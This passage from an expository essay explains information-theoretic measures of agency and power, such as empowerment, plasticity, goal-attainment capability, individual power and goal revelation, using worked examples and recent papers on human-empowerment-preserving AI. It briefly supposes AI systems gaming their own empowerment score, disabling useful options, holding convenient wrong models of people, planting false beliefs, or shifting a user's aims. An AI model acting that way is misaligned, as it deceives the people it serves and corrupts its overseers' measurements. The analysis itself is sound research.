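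This works as long as the channel describes what actions would do. A modeller who knows the rules of a maze can write that channel down, but someone who estimates it from records of the woman's behaviour would credit her with 0.53 bits. Comparing only days with the same sky would correct this error but could introduce the opposite one. If a shopkeeper lowers an awning exactly when the sky is cloudy, the records contain no cloudy day with the awning up, so the analyst would find no sign that it keeps the pavement dry. To measure that effect, someone has to leave the awning up on some cloudy days.

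### Cutting the wire

Influence can also leave no correlation. Many staircases have a lamp with a switch on each floor, and the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. Ben, upstairs, sets his switch at random. Anna, downstairs, sees Ben's switch and always puts hers in the same position, so the lamp stays off. The mutual information between Anna's switch and the lamp is zero because the lamp never changes, even though Anna is the one keeping it off.

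Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, propose a measure that captures this. They treat each causal link as a wire and measure what happens when someone cuts it:

1. Cut the wire from Anna's switch to the lamp.
2. Feed the lamp's end of the wire with random signals. These have the same frequencies as Anna's switch positions but no connection to where her switch actually is.
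3. Compare the probabilities of all the variables together before the cut, P, with those after it, P′. The strength of the link is Σ P log₂(P/P′).

Before the cut, the lamp is always off, and the switches are both up half the time and both down half the time. After the cut, the lamp is on half the time in either position, so there are four situations, each with probability ¼. The two original situations are each half as likely as before, so the strength of Anna's link is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

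The information flow from Anna's switch to the lamp is zero, because if an experimenter sets her switch without regard to Ben's, the lamp is on half the time in either position. Ay and Polani's measure also has a version that holds other variables fixed, but the flow is still zero when Ben's switch is held fixed, because Anna copies it and her switch stops varying too. If Anna and Ben instead both followed a signal from a third person, holding Ben's switch fixed would give a flow of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues object that the strength of a link should depend on how the lamp responds and on how often each combination of switch positions occurs, but not on why the switches agree.

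As with the hotel's upside-down switches, Anna's empowerment is zero if she cannot see Ben's switch and 1 bit if she can. State-dependent empowerment therefore agrees with the result of cutting the wire here, but the information flow does not.

Unlike capacity, the strength of a link depends on how the agent usually acts. For a single switch connected to a single lamp, the strength equals the ordinary mutual information between them. It therefore varies with how a person uses the switch, and is zero for someone who never turns the lamp off, while the capacity stays the same. Janzing and colleagues considered capacity but decided against it because they wanted to measure factual rather than potential influence, and because the effects of rarely used inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Those are good reasons for someone studying what did happen, but a measure that falls to zero when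 an agent doesn't use an option is the wrong one for studying what the agent could do.

Link strengths also do not add up to shares of credit. In the staircase, each switch's link has a strength of 1 bit, and the two links together also have a strength of 1 bit. When links are redundant, their separate strengths can sum to less than their joint strength. If three messengers carry the same yes-or-no message to a general who follows the majority, cutting any one link changes nothing, so each has a strength of zero, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. *Quantifying Causal Influences* contains both kinds of case. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) adds that this measure was never meant to attribute influence to separate causes and fails when used that way.

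### Directed information

So far each action has had one outcome. Over several rounds, an agent sees the results of its early actions before it chooses the later ones, and plain mutual information again mismeasures the agent's influence. Suppose the woman decides each morning whether to wear a coat, before she knows the day's weather. It rains at random on half the days. She always wears the coat on Monday, and on Tuesday she wears it only if it rained on Monday. Her two decisions and the two days' weather have 1 bit of mutual information, all of it because Monday's rain affected whether she wore the coat on Tuesday.

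*Directed information* leaves out this backward part. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, credit its present form to a 1990 paper by the information theorist James Massey and its origins to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s. Its main use has been to find the capacity of channels with feedback and memory. For n rounds in which action Aᵢ comes just before observation Oᵢ, the definition is

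I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σ I(A₁:ᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n

Here A₁:ᵢ means the actions from round 1 to round i, and the bar means "given". Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the newest observation, once the earlier observations are known. Ordinary mutual information is the same sum, except that every term includes all n actions, even those taken after the observation.

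For the coat, the Monday term, I(A₁;O₁), and the Tuesday term, I(A₁,A₂;O₂|O₁), are both zero because the coat has no effect on the rain. The missing bit appears in the other direction, where the sum Σ I(O₁:ᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁:ᵢ₋₁) for i from 2 to n measures the information that past observations provide about each new action. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two directions always add up to the ordinary mutual information, which here is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

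Directed information accounts for the order of events, but it does not always identify the cause. Janzing et al. show this with a system like the two colleagues who copy each other's shirts. One colleague's past shirts are enough to predict that colleague's next shirt, so the other's shirts add nothing to the prediction. Every day after the first therefore contributes zero to the directed information, even though each colleague's shirt determines what the other wears the next day.

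### Closed-loop empowerment

Taking the maximum over policies solves this problem. The *closed-loop* form of empowerment, which Capdepuy built on Massey's work, is

E = max over policies of I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ)

where a policy may use everything the agent has seen and done so far. One possible policy for a colleague is to choose a shirt by tossing a coin. Under that policy the copying becomes visible, and each shirt carries 1 bit to the other colleague's next one.

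The form in the previous section is called *open-loop* because the agent fixes all its actions in advance. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) adopt a closed-loop form in the spirit of a 2025 paper by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani. They explain that it is never lower than the open-loop form because its policies include fixed action sequences, for which directed information equals mutual information. The closed-loop form also counts every reading instead of only the last, so its values aren't directly comparable with the maze figures given earlier.

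Feedback does not raise the capacity of a channel that works the same way every time, but it can when earlier events change what later actions do. For example, a traveller boards a train that is equally likely to end up in England or in France. On arrival she will order tea or coffee, in English or in French. The waiter brings what she ordered if she speaks his language, and otherwise brings either drink at random. If she has to choose her drink and language before departure, she uses the right language half the time, and her empowerment is 0.5 bits. If she can wait until she sees where she is, her empowerment is 1 bit.

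Animals and people nearly always act in this second way, but Salge and colleagues noted in their 2013 introduction that most calculations up to then had used only the open-loop form, which is mathematically simpler. The open-loop figure may be far too low for an agent that has to respond to others.

Other agents affect an agent's empowerment through the channel. When a robot and a person act at the same time, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute the probabilities of the next state by averaging over the robot's policy. A change in that policy may therefore raise or lower the person's empowerment, even if the person's own body, knowledge and options stay the same.

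### Plasticity

Directed information from an agent's actions to its observations leaves out the information that flows back from observations to actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as this backward part, the directed information from its observations to its actions. Where several environments are possible, plasticity is the maximum over environments, just as empowerment is the maximum over policies. Plasticity is positive exactly when, at some step, the agent's past observations and actions together predict its next action better than its past actions alone. An agent that always acts the same way or follows a fixed programme of actions has zero plasticity.

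Formally, an agent and an environment are the same kind of object. An agent receives observations and returns actions, while an environment receives actions and returns observations. Swapping the labels turns the agent's plasticity into the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment into the environment's plasticity. The proof is short because each pair of names refers to the same directed information.

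Oddly, this measure gives every agent in a deterministic environment zero plasticity, however closely it watches, because its own past actions already determine what it will see. Abel and colleagues suggest one could instead measure how observations change an agent's memory or internal state. An agent that remembers only a few steps may be unable to predict what it will see, even in a deterministic environment.

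### The tension between the two

Abel and colleagues also proved that there is a limit on plasticity and empowerment together. The theorem concerns one agent with a fixed policy in one environment. No maximum over policies remains, so "empowerment" here means the information that the agent's actual behaviour sends, which is better called its *realised influence*. If the agent can choose among |A| actions and receive |O| different observations, then over n rounds

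realised influence + plasticity ≤ n × the smaller of log₂|A| and log₂|O|

The proof follows from the conservation law. The two quantities add up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. That entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. (For windows of time that start later, the printed formula counts a window from a to b as b − a rounds, although it contains b − a + 1.)

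Some pairs of agent and environment reach the limit with plasticity alone, as when an agent echoes every random symbol it receives, and others reach it with influence alone. Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. At one end, the lamp flickers at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the lamp but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the lamp completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the lamp beyond the effects of its own actions.

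The theorem requires plasticity and empowerment to be measured over the same stretches of time, so an agent can listen first and act later without running into the limit. The limit also does not force a trade-off on an agent well below it. An agent with thousands of possible actions and observations may be able to increase both quantities for a long time. Abel and colleagues write that an agent's plasticity strictly determines how much empowerment it can achieve, but they proved only an upper bound.

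### When the environment is mostly other agents

Much of a sub-agent's environment is the rest of the composite agent, so the mirror result implies that a sub-agent can influence the others only to the extent that they respond to it. If a firm adopts an employee's yes-or-no recommendation nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the employee has 0.53 bits of empowerment over the decision. The employee would have none if the managers decided before reading the recommendation, even if the advice were good.

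When there are only two agents, one agent's empowerment exactly equals the other's plasticity. In Abel and colleagues' example of a two-player poker game, Bob's empowerment is Alice's plasticity. In a larger group, one member's empowerment equals the plasticity of everything around that member taken together, so the equality does not show which other member is responding. Correlation between two particular members does not show this either, since both may be reacting to a common cause.

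The tension theorem is easier to misread. In a simple example, a clerk stocks either red or blue paper each day. Every evening a manager picks the next day's colour at random and tells the clerk, who can also see what was stocked that day. Because the clerk has two actions, plasticity and realised influence can total at most 1 bit a day. A clerk who always obeys has 1 bit of plasticity and no realised influence, because the order already determines the colour. A clerk who ignores the orders and tosses a coin has no plasticity and 1 bit of realised influence. A clerk who obeys each order with probability 3/4 has 0.19 bits of plasticity and 0.81 bits of realised influence.

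Realised influence is thus highest for the clerk who tosses a coin, which is not what people usually mean by power. Closed-loop empowerment is the same for all three clerks, 1 bit a day or 7 bits over a week, because any of them could have stocked either colour. The theorem limits how much a sub-agent can both follow others and surprise them, but it does not imply that a responsive sub-agent must give up its capacity to do otherwise.

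That capacity does fall if the manager punishes disobedience, for example by locking the cupboard for the rest of the week after the first wrong colour. For a given set of orders, the clerk can then bring about only eight outcomes, because the first disobedience can come on any of the seven days or not at all. The clerk's empowerment over the week is log₂ 8 = 3 bits instead of 7. A clerk who always obeys would leave the same records under either manager, with the same plasticity and realised influence. Distinguishing the loyal employee from the cult member therefore requires knowing what would happen if they disobeyed.

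## Power as the ability to reach goals

Empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes alike, whether or not anyone might want them. The clerk who stocks red or blue paper each day has 7 bits of empowerment over a week, because there are 128 possible sequences of colours, though probably nobody cares which one occurs. A third colour would raise the figure to 11.1 bits, whereas the right to resign at the end of the week would add only 1 bit, because it is a single yes-or-no choice.

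Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) showed that under three plausible axioms, the only way to compare sets of options is to count the options in each. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of such a count. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) discusses a well-known objection based on an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose someone with twelve equally good options gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. By a simple count their freedom has grown, and their empowerment would rise from 3.58 to 3.70 bits. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only the options that a reasonable person might consider best.

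Ignoring goals has a practical advantage, because an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment doesn't have to work out what the person wants (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025). Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to keep this advantage while bringing goals back in. Their measure covers many goals a person might have, without guessing which one the person does have.

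### Goal-attainment capability

In this theory, a goal is a set of states of the world, namely those in which the person would have what they wanted. *Goal-attainment capability*, C, is the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. For a person in state s and a goal g, there are three cases:

- If s already satisfies g, then C(s,g) = 1.
- If s does not satisfy g and nothing more can happen, then C(s,g) = 0.
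- Otherwise, C(s,g) = γ × the average of C(s′,g) over the possible next states s′.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the next states depend on what the person would do while pursuing g and on what everyone else does.

Suppose a woman in a village wants to reach the nearest town. She needs a bus to the station, which comes 80% of the time, and then a train, which runs 90% of the time. If either fails, she cannot try again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step, one can calculate her capability by working backwards from the town. It is 1 in town, 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 at the station, and 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.855 ≈ 0.65 at home. Without the discount, her capability at home would be 0.72, the probability of reaching the town.

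Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from six axioms:

- Capability depends only on the probabilities of what happens.
- It is 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach.
- It is 1 exactly when the person has attained the goal.
- For a goal not yet attained, it depends only on how likely each level of capability is at the next step.
- That dependence is continuous and increasing.
- If two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, the capability in that shared state doesn't affect which situation is better.

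The axioms imply, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, that C(s,g) = F(average of f(C(s′,g))) for some increasing functions F and f, but don't determine which functions. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest ones, where f leaves its input unchanged and F multiplies its input by γ, and call this a pragmatic choice.

If f squared each capability and F took the square root before discounting, all six axioms would still hold, but a goal that depended on a fair coin toss would have a capability of 0.71 before discounting instead of the 0.5 that the simple choice gives. Some discounting is unavoidable because the third axiom keeps the capability for an unattained goal below 1 even if success is certain. Heitzig and Potham require this because goals can become irrelevant over time.

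### From capabilities to individual power

*Individual power* combines a person's capabilities for all their possible goals into one number:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

The sum runs over the possible goals g. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Without discounting, someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power. In general, 2^I is an effective number of goals within reach.

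Suppose the woman's possible goals are to be at home, in the village shop or in town. She is at home, so her capability for that goal is 1. Her capability is 0.95 for the shop, which is one certain step away, and 0.65 for the town. With ζ = 2, the squared capabilities sum to 1 + 0.90 + 0.42 = 2.32, and her individual power is 1.22 bits. This would rise to 1.36 bits if the bus always came. If the shop closed instead, her power would fall to 0.51 bits.

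Seven axioms lead to the formula. They work together, so the last column of the table gives only the main contribution of each.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | The labels of the goals don't matter | Every goal enters in the same way |
| Monotonicity | Power rises continuously with each capability | Increasing functions |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power | A sum with one term per goal |
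| Unreachable goals | Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A term of zero for a capability of zero |
| Reliability preference | Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | ζ greater than 1 |
| Delay invariance | Discounting all capabilities by the same factor leaves rankings unchanged | The power law C^ζ |
| Additivity | In two independent games played side by side, power adds up | The logarithm |

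The set of goals must also have *coverage*, meaning that every state satisfies at least one goal. A person therefore always attains at least one goal, and I never falls below zero.

The case for the logarithm is weaker than the table suggests. Heitzig and Potham (2025) called this choice "somewhat arbitrary" in an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The 2026 proof derives the logarithm from additivity by multiplying the capabilities for goals in independent games, but this multiplication is exact only without discounting. If two goals are each one certain step away, discounting gives each a capability of 0.95. Reaching both at once also takes one step, so the joint capability is 0.95, while the product is 0.90.

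The value ζ = 2 is mostly a convention. The main argument for it is symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits, and with ζ = 2, someone for whom chance picks one of the k outcomes has −log₂ k bits. But −log₂ k is possible only if the present state satisfies none of the goals, which coverage rules out.

Reliability preference has the most debatable consequences. Suppose a diner can order meat or fish, and the kitchen gets the order right 70% of the time. With ζ = 2, and leaving out discounting and the goal already attained, the sum is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98. At a restaurant that serves everyone fish, the sum is 1² + 0² = 1, so the diner has slightly more individual power there, despite having no choice. Empowerment ranks the two restaurants the other way round, with 0.12 bits at the unreliable one and zero at the other. Having the choice gives the diner more individual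 power only if the kitchen gets more than about 71% of orders right. It is odd to say that the diner is more powerful without a choice, even if many people would rather be sure of getting fish.

With ζ = 1, the formula is closer to empowerment. Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power is then at least as large as empowerment for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, where each possible outcome is one goal. For the faulty light switch, which works nine times in ten, individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

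### When more options mean less power

Because capability depends on what a person would do, it can take mistakes into account. Heitzig and Potham use the Boltzmann model, a standard model of limited rationality in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight. When one of k options achieves the person's goal, that option has a weight of e^β and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the capability for each goal is e^β/(e^β + k − 1). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes.

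Take a diner with β = 2 and a menu on which every dish is one possible goal. Again leaving out discounting and goals already attained, and with ζ = 2, the figures are:

| Dishes | Chance of choosing the right one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 | 5.64 |

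Individual power peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is between six and seven in this example. With 50 dishes, the diner has less power than someone who gets a fixed meal. Empowerment, however, keeps rising as the menu gets longer, because its definition does not account for the diner's mistakes.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first, built into the Boltzmann model, is that each additional wrong dish causes the same amount of confusion, however easy it is to ignore. A diner who knows what they want and has an alphabetical menu would not be ten times worse off with ten times as many dishes. The second is that ζ is greater than 1, which represents a preference for reliability. With ζ = 1, individual power would rise with every extra dish towards a limit of 2.89 bits. Limited rationality therefore makes long menus disempowering only when combined with this preference.

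Heitzig and Potham draw similar conclusions about commands. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%, an assistant that maximizes the person's immediate individual power would ask for confirmation once before acting. One that maximizes empowerment would have no reason to ask.

The 2025 version also includes a small simulation in which a locked door separates a human from a target square. In all five training runs, a robot that maximized a long-term measure based on the human's power learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the human wanted to reach. The simulation does little to distinguish the two measures, because opening the door also lets the human reach more squares and so increases the human's empowerment.

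### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call *goal revelation*. It is the mutual information between the goal G that a person pursues and the trajectory ξ, the sequence of states that follows. In other words, it is how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They proved that

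B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

where B is a floor computed from individual power. The setting is one person and one robot over a fixed number of steps. Both see the full state of the world, but only the person knows the goal, which stays the same throughout. Empowerment here is the closed-loop form.

Empowerment is the maximum directed information from a person's actions to the trajectory, over all the ways the person could act. The way they actually act, averaged over their possible goals, is one of these, so the directed information it produces can't exceed empowerment.

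Directed information is at least as large as goal revelation because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. This inequality would fail if the robot knew the goal and acted on it directly. The gap between the two is the influence that remains unexplained once the observer knows the goal, and it comes from randomness in the person's behaviour. The gap is zero if the person's goal and what they have seen fully determine their actions.

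The floor B takes more work. It requires N possible goals that are equally likely in the observer's eyes. No trajectory may satisfy two of them, and none of them may be satisfied at the start. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The observer watches the trajectory and guesses the goal that it satisfied. If it satisfied none, the observer names some default goal.
2. When the person pursues g, the guess is right at least as often as they attain g. That probability is at least C(s,g), and therefore at least C(s,g)^ζ.
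3. Averaged over all N goals, the guess is right with a probability of at least 2^I/N. It is therefore wrong with a probability of at most e = 1 − 2^I/N.
4. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be if they can guess this well. At most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1) bits remain, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.
5. Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty gives B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1). If e is no better than the error rate of random guessing, B is zero.

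If a person would attain each of four goals 90% of the time, the lower bound is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2 when ζ = 1. It falls to 1.00 bits when ζ = 2, because squaring the capabilities loosens the bound on the observer's guesses.

In the faulty light switch example, with ζ = 1 and "lamp on" and "lamp off" as the goals, all four quantities in the chain equal 0.53 bits. The person's individual power is 0.85 bits, more than their empowerment, so individual power could not be the lowest quantity in the chain. But B rises whenever individual power rises above zero, so an assistant that increases a person's individual power also increases the minimum amount that their behaviour reveals. The assistant does not necessarily maximize the amount revealed.

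Real goals often overlap, since someone can be in town and with a friend at the same time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate such goals by counting only the first one the person reaches. A woman who passes through the shop on her way to town therefore counts as not having reached the town, which loosens the bound. They also depart from Heitzig and Potham by dropping coverage. A person who can attain none of the goals has an individual power of minus infinity, and B is zero.

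### Nine bits of useless control

A high value at the top of the chain does not guarantee high values further down. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person stands in a hub that has doors to four rooms and a board with seven switches. The person wants to be in one of the rooms. They have three steps, and at each step they can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot decides whether the doors work or the switches work.

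If the switches work, the person can flip one of seven switches or leave the board alone at each step, which gives them eight distinguishable options. Over three steps, that makes 8³ = 512 possible trajectories and an empowerment of 9 bits. But the doors stay shut, so the person's capability for every goal is zero. If they keep trying the door they want, nothing happens, and an observer learns nothing about their goal.

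If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and stay there, or wait in the hub throughout. That makes 13 trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. The person can reach each goal with certainty, and goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals.

| What the robot allows | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Capability for each goal |
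|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore disable the doors. With more switches or more steps, the difference in empowerment grows without limit. The person might use the switches to signal which room they want, but this could raise goal revelation to at most 2 bits and would not open a door.

The example is artificial, but the imbalance it shows is common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. Yet anything that lets a person rearrange the dust adds far more to their empowerment than a working vacuum cleaner does.

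### An interface that gets every goal wrong

Goal revelation also has a flaw. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface with one button for each. The interface delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal (1 bit) nine times in ten and nothing the rest of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

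Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that pressing the button for one goal produces the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the intended goal nine times in ten, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so both capabilities fall from 0.9 to zero, and the floor B from 0.53 bits to zero. If the person can only press one of the two buttons once, their empowerment stays at 0.9 bits after the swap.

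The same holds for any number of goals. Relabelling which outcome goes with which goal does not change goal revelation, so even its highest value does not guarantee that a person can attain any goal. Only the quantities in the chain that are based on attainment can give this guarantee.

The person's capabilities are zero only because they keep pressing the same button. Someone who noticed the swap would press the other one, and their capabilities would return to 0.9. Goal-attainment capability can represent this difference in knowledge, given a correct account of what the person knows and would do.

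### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments that they had not designed to separate them. Each environment had 50 states. In every state, a person made one choice among eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. These outcomes were also the possible goals. The simulated person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal, and the researchers set ζ = 1 and left out discounting.

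The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor B 0.274 bits. Most of what observers could not learn about the goal was due to chance in the outcomes. A much smaller part, 0.138 bits on average, arose because the same action was sometimes best for two different goals.

The researchers used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similarly the quantities ranked the 50 states of each environment. Tau was 0.75 for empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 for goal revelation and B, and 0.58 for empowerment and B. A tau of 0.75 means the two measures put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order.

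The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and B in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also small, since the state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

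Neither the switchboard problem nor the swapped wires could occur in these simulated environments, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal and nothing was mislabelled. Agreement between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from a tau of 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation suggests that empowerment is a fair substitute for a goal-based measure where all outcomes matter about equally, which is seldom the case in real environments.

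### A floor from interaction logs

The floor B depends on what would happen if a person pursued goals that they may not have, and no record of actual behaviour contains that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor, the *satisfaction floor*, from two averages that a deployed system's logs could supply. One is P, the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they pursued. The other is K, the average number of goals, intended or not, that a session satisfies. With N possible goals, K/N is how often a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Then

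goal revelation ≥ P log₂ [P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)]

The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from chance. Goals may overlap here, but the formula still assumes that users pursue each equally often.

Suppose a service has ten possible goals, and the average session satisfies two of them, so the chance rate is 20%. If users get what they came for in 80% of sessions, the floor is 1.2 bits. If their success rate drops to 50%, the floor falls to 0.32 bits. A regulator or operator could watch for such a drop as a sign that users are losing control.

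However, if the service always withheld what the user wanted and delivered two other things, P would be zero but the floor would again be 0.32 bits, because consistently thwarting people also reveals their goals. Anyone who uses the floor should therefore check whether P is above or below the chance rate. For many purposes, P alone would be more informative.

The logs must also state which goal each user was pursuing. Someone has to ask users or infer this, although the measure was attractive partly because it avoided such guesses. Users who have given up on a goal and stopped asking for it don't appear in the logs, so a service could score better as its users expected less of it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system to raise its own score, because this would corrupt the measurement.

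### The choice of goals and the model of behaviour

The results of the goal-based approach depend on how someone lists the possible goals. Suppose the list replaces the village woman's goal "in town" with ten separate goals, one for each shop in town she might want to visit. If her capability for each is still 0.65, her individual power rises from 1.22 to 2.61 bits, although her situation is unchanged. Closing the village shop now reduces her power by 0.23 bits, compared with 0.71 with the shorter list. An assistant that followed the longer list would give much less weight to the village.

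Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such lists can distort the measure and that someone could manipulate them. They suggest avoiding the choice of goals by treating every possible continuation of events as a goal. This brings back the original problem, because each pattern of switches then counts as a goal. In the hub with the four rooms, without discounting and for a person who makes no mistakes, this version gives 9.2 bits if the switches work and 4.8 bits if the doors work, so the useless board again scores higher.

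Research on freedom of choice has not settled the matter either. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count an option only if removing it would reduce a person's freedom. On one interpretation, such an option is the best available under at least one preference ordering from a reference set. Their candidates for this set include the different points of view a single person might take, the preferences of everyone in the person's society, and all the preferences a reasonable person might have. These sets can give very different answers, and some writers deny that preferences should play any role. The same dispute arises over which goals to list for an AI system. Still, any list that leaves out the patterns of switches gives the right answer about the doors, so people can agree on many comparisons without agreeing on a complete list.

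The model of behaviour matters just as much. In the menu example, a diner with β = 2 does best with six or seven dishes, while a diner with β = 4 does best with about 54. An assistant that assumed β = 4 for the first diner would offer 54 dishes and conclude that it had greatly increased the diner's power, but the diner's actual individual power would be −0.31 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking", in which a system's convenient but inaccurate model of people makes its policy look empowering. They also note that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain more goals, for example by making them expect cooperation instead of conflict.

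Even a complete model may not give a single answer. The supplement to the 2025 version describes a person who repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one that ends all chance of further reward. The value of the good action depends on how well the person will choose later, which in turn depends on that value, so low and high expectations can both be self-fulfilling. At one level of rationality, the equations have three solutions, in which the person chooses well 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. The 2026 version avoids this by taking the behaviour model as given and assuming that no state recurs.

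Individual power doesn't detect a change in what a person wants if the list of goals and the person's capabilities stay the same. If an adviser talks a woman out of wanting to see her friends, her capability for seeing them is unaffected, because it concerns what would happen if she did pursue that goal. Similarly, the measure can show that a cult member who tried to leave would fail, but it registers no loss if the member could leave and has merely stopped wanting to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures how much a person loses by relying on an AI adviser, in terms of what they can still secure for their initial aims. It explicitly leaves aside cases where the relationship changes the aims themselves.

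## What two agents can do together

The measures so far describe one agent and treat everyone else as part of its surroundings. But the sub-agents of a composite agent act at the same time, and what each can bring about depends on what the others do. A model with two agents and a single step is enough to compare a pair's capacity with its members' capacities.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, model two agents acting on a shared world. One agent takes action A and the other action B, and together these produce the next state of the world, R, with probability p(r|a,b). Both agents see R in full. The world always starts in the same state, so neither agent needs to learn anything about it before acting. The variable C represents whatever the agents share from their past, such as a plan or a signal. Their actions can depend on each other only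 through C. The model does not address whether the agents want the same thing or compete for control.

Without C, this is a *multiple-access channel*, in which several senders use the same channel to reach one receiver, as when two phones transmit to the same mast. All the influence of both agents has to pass through R, so the capacity of this channel limits what their sensors can pick up later. The model also describes one agent with two actuators, such as a person with two hands, so it suits composite agents, which one can view as several agents or as one.

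### Total and joint capacity

*Total capacity* is the most information that the agents can send into the world when they choose their actions independently. *Joint capacity* is the most they can send when their actions may be coordinated:

Total capacity = max over p(a)p(b) of I(A,B;R)

Joint capacity = max over p(a,b) of I(A,B;R)

I(A,B;R) is the information that the two actions together provide about the resulting state. Total capacity never exceeds joint capacity, because the joint distributions p(a,b) include every pair of independent choices, and the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller.

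Joint capacity treats the two agents as a single agent whose actions are pairs of actions, so the ordinary Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it. Total capacity is harder to compute, because a mixture of independent distributions is usually not independent. If two people both say "yes" on half of all days and both say "no" on the others, their answers are independent on any given day but perfectly correlated overall. Search methods that rely on mixing independent distributions therefore don't work. Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues (2022), in *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels*, cite a proof that computing total capacity to high precision is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for all cases.

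### The adder world

Suppose Anna and Ben can each turn an electric heater on or off, and a meter shows how many heaters are running. The outcome is the sum of two binary actions. If both toss fair coins to choose, the meter shows 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. As in other deterministic worlds, the information sent is the entropy of the reading, here 1.5 bits, which is the total capacity.

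Three readings can carry at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, when each occurs a third of the time. Anna and Ben can achieve this if both heaters are on a third of the time, both are off a third of the time, and each of the two mixed cases occurs a sixth of the time, so their joint capacity is 1.585 bits. The heaters now match two-thirds of the time, which amounts to 0.082 bits of coordination. The gain in capacity is slightly larger, at 0.085 bits.

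This surprised Capdepuy and colleagues, who had expected that the gain could not exceed the coordination. That limit held for most of the channels they sampled from a grid of about 1.5 million, each with two actions per agent and four outcomes. They could not explain the exceptions, but suggested that the shared information might somehow count twice.

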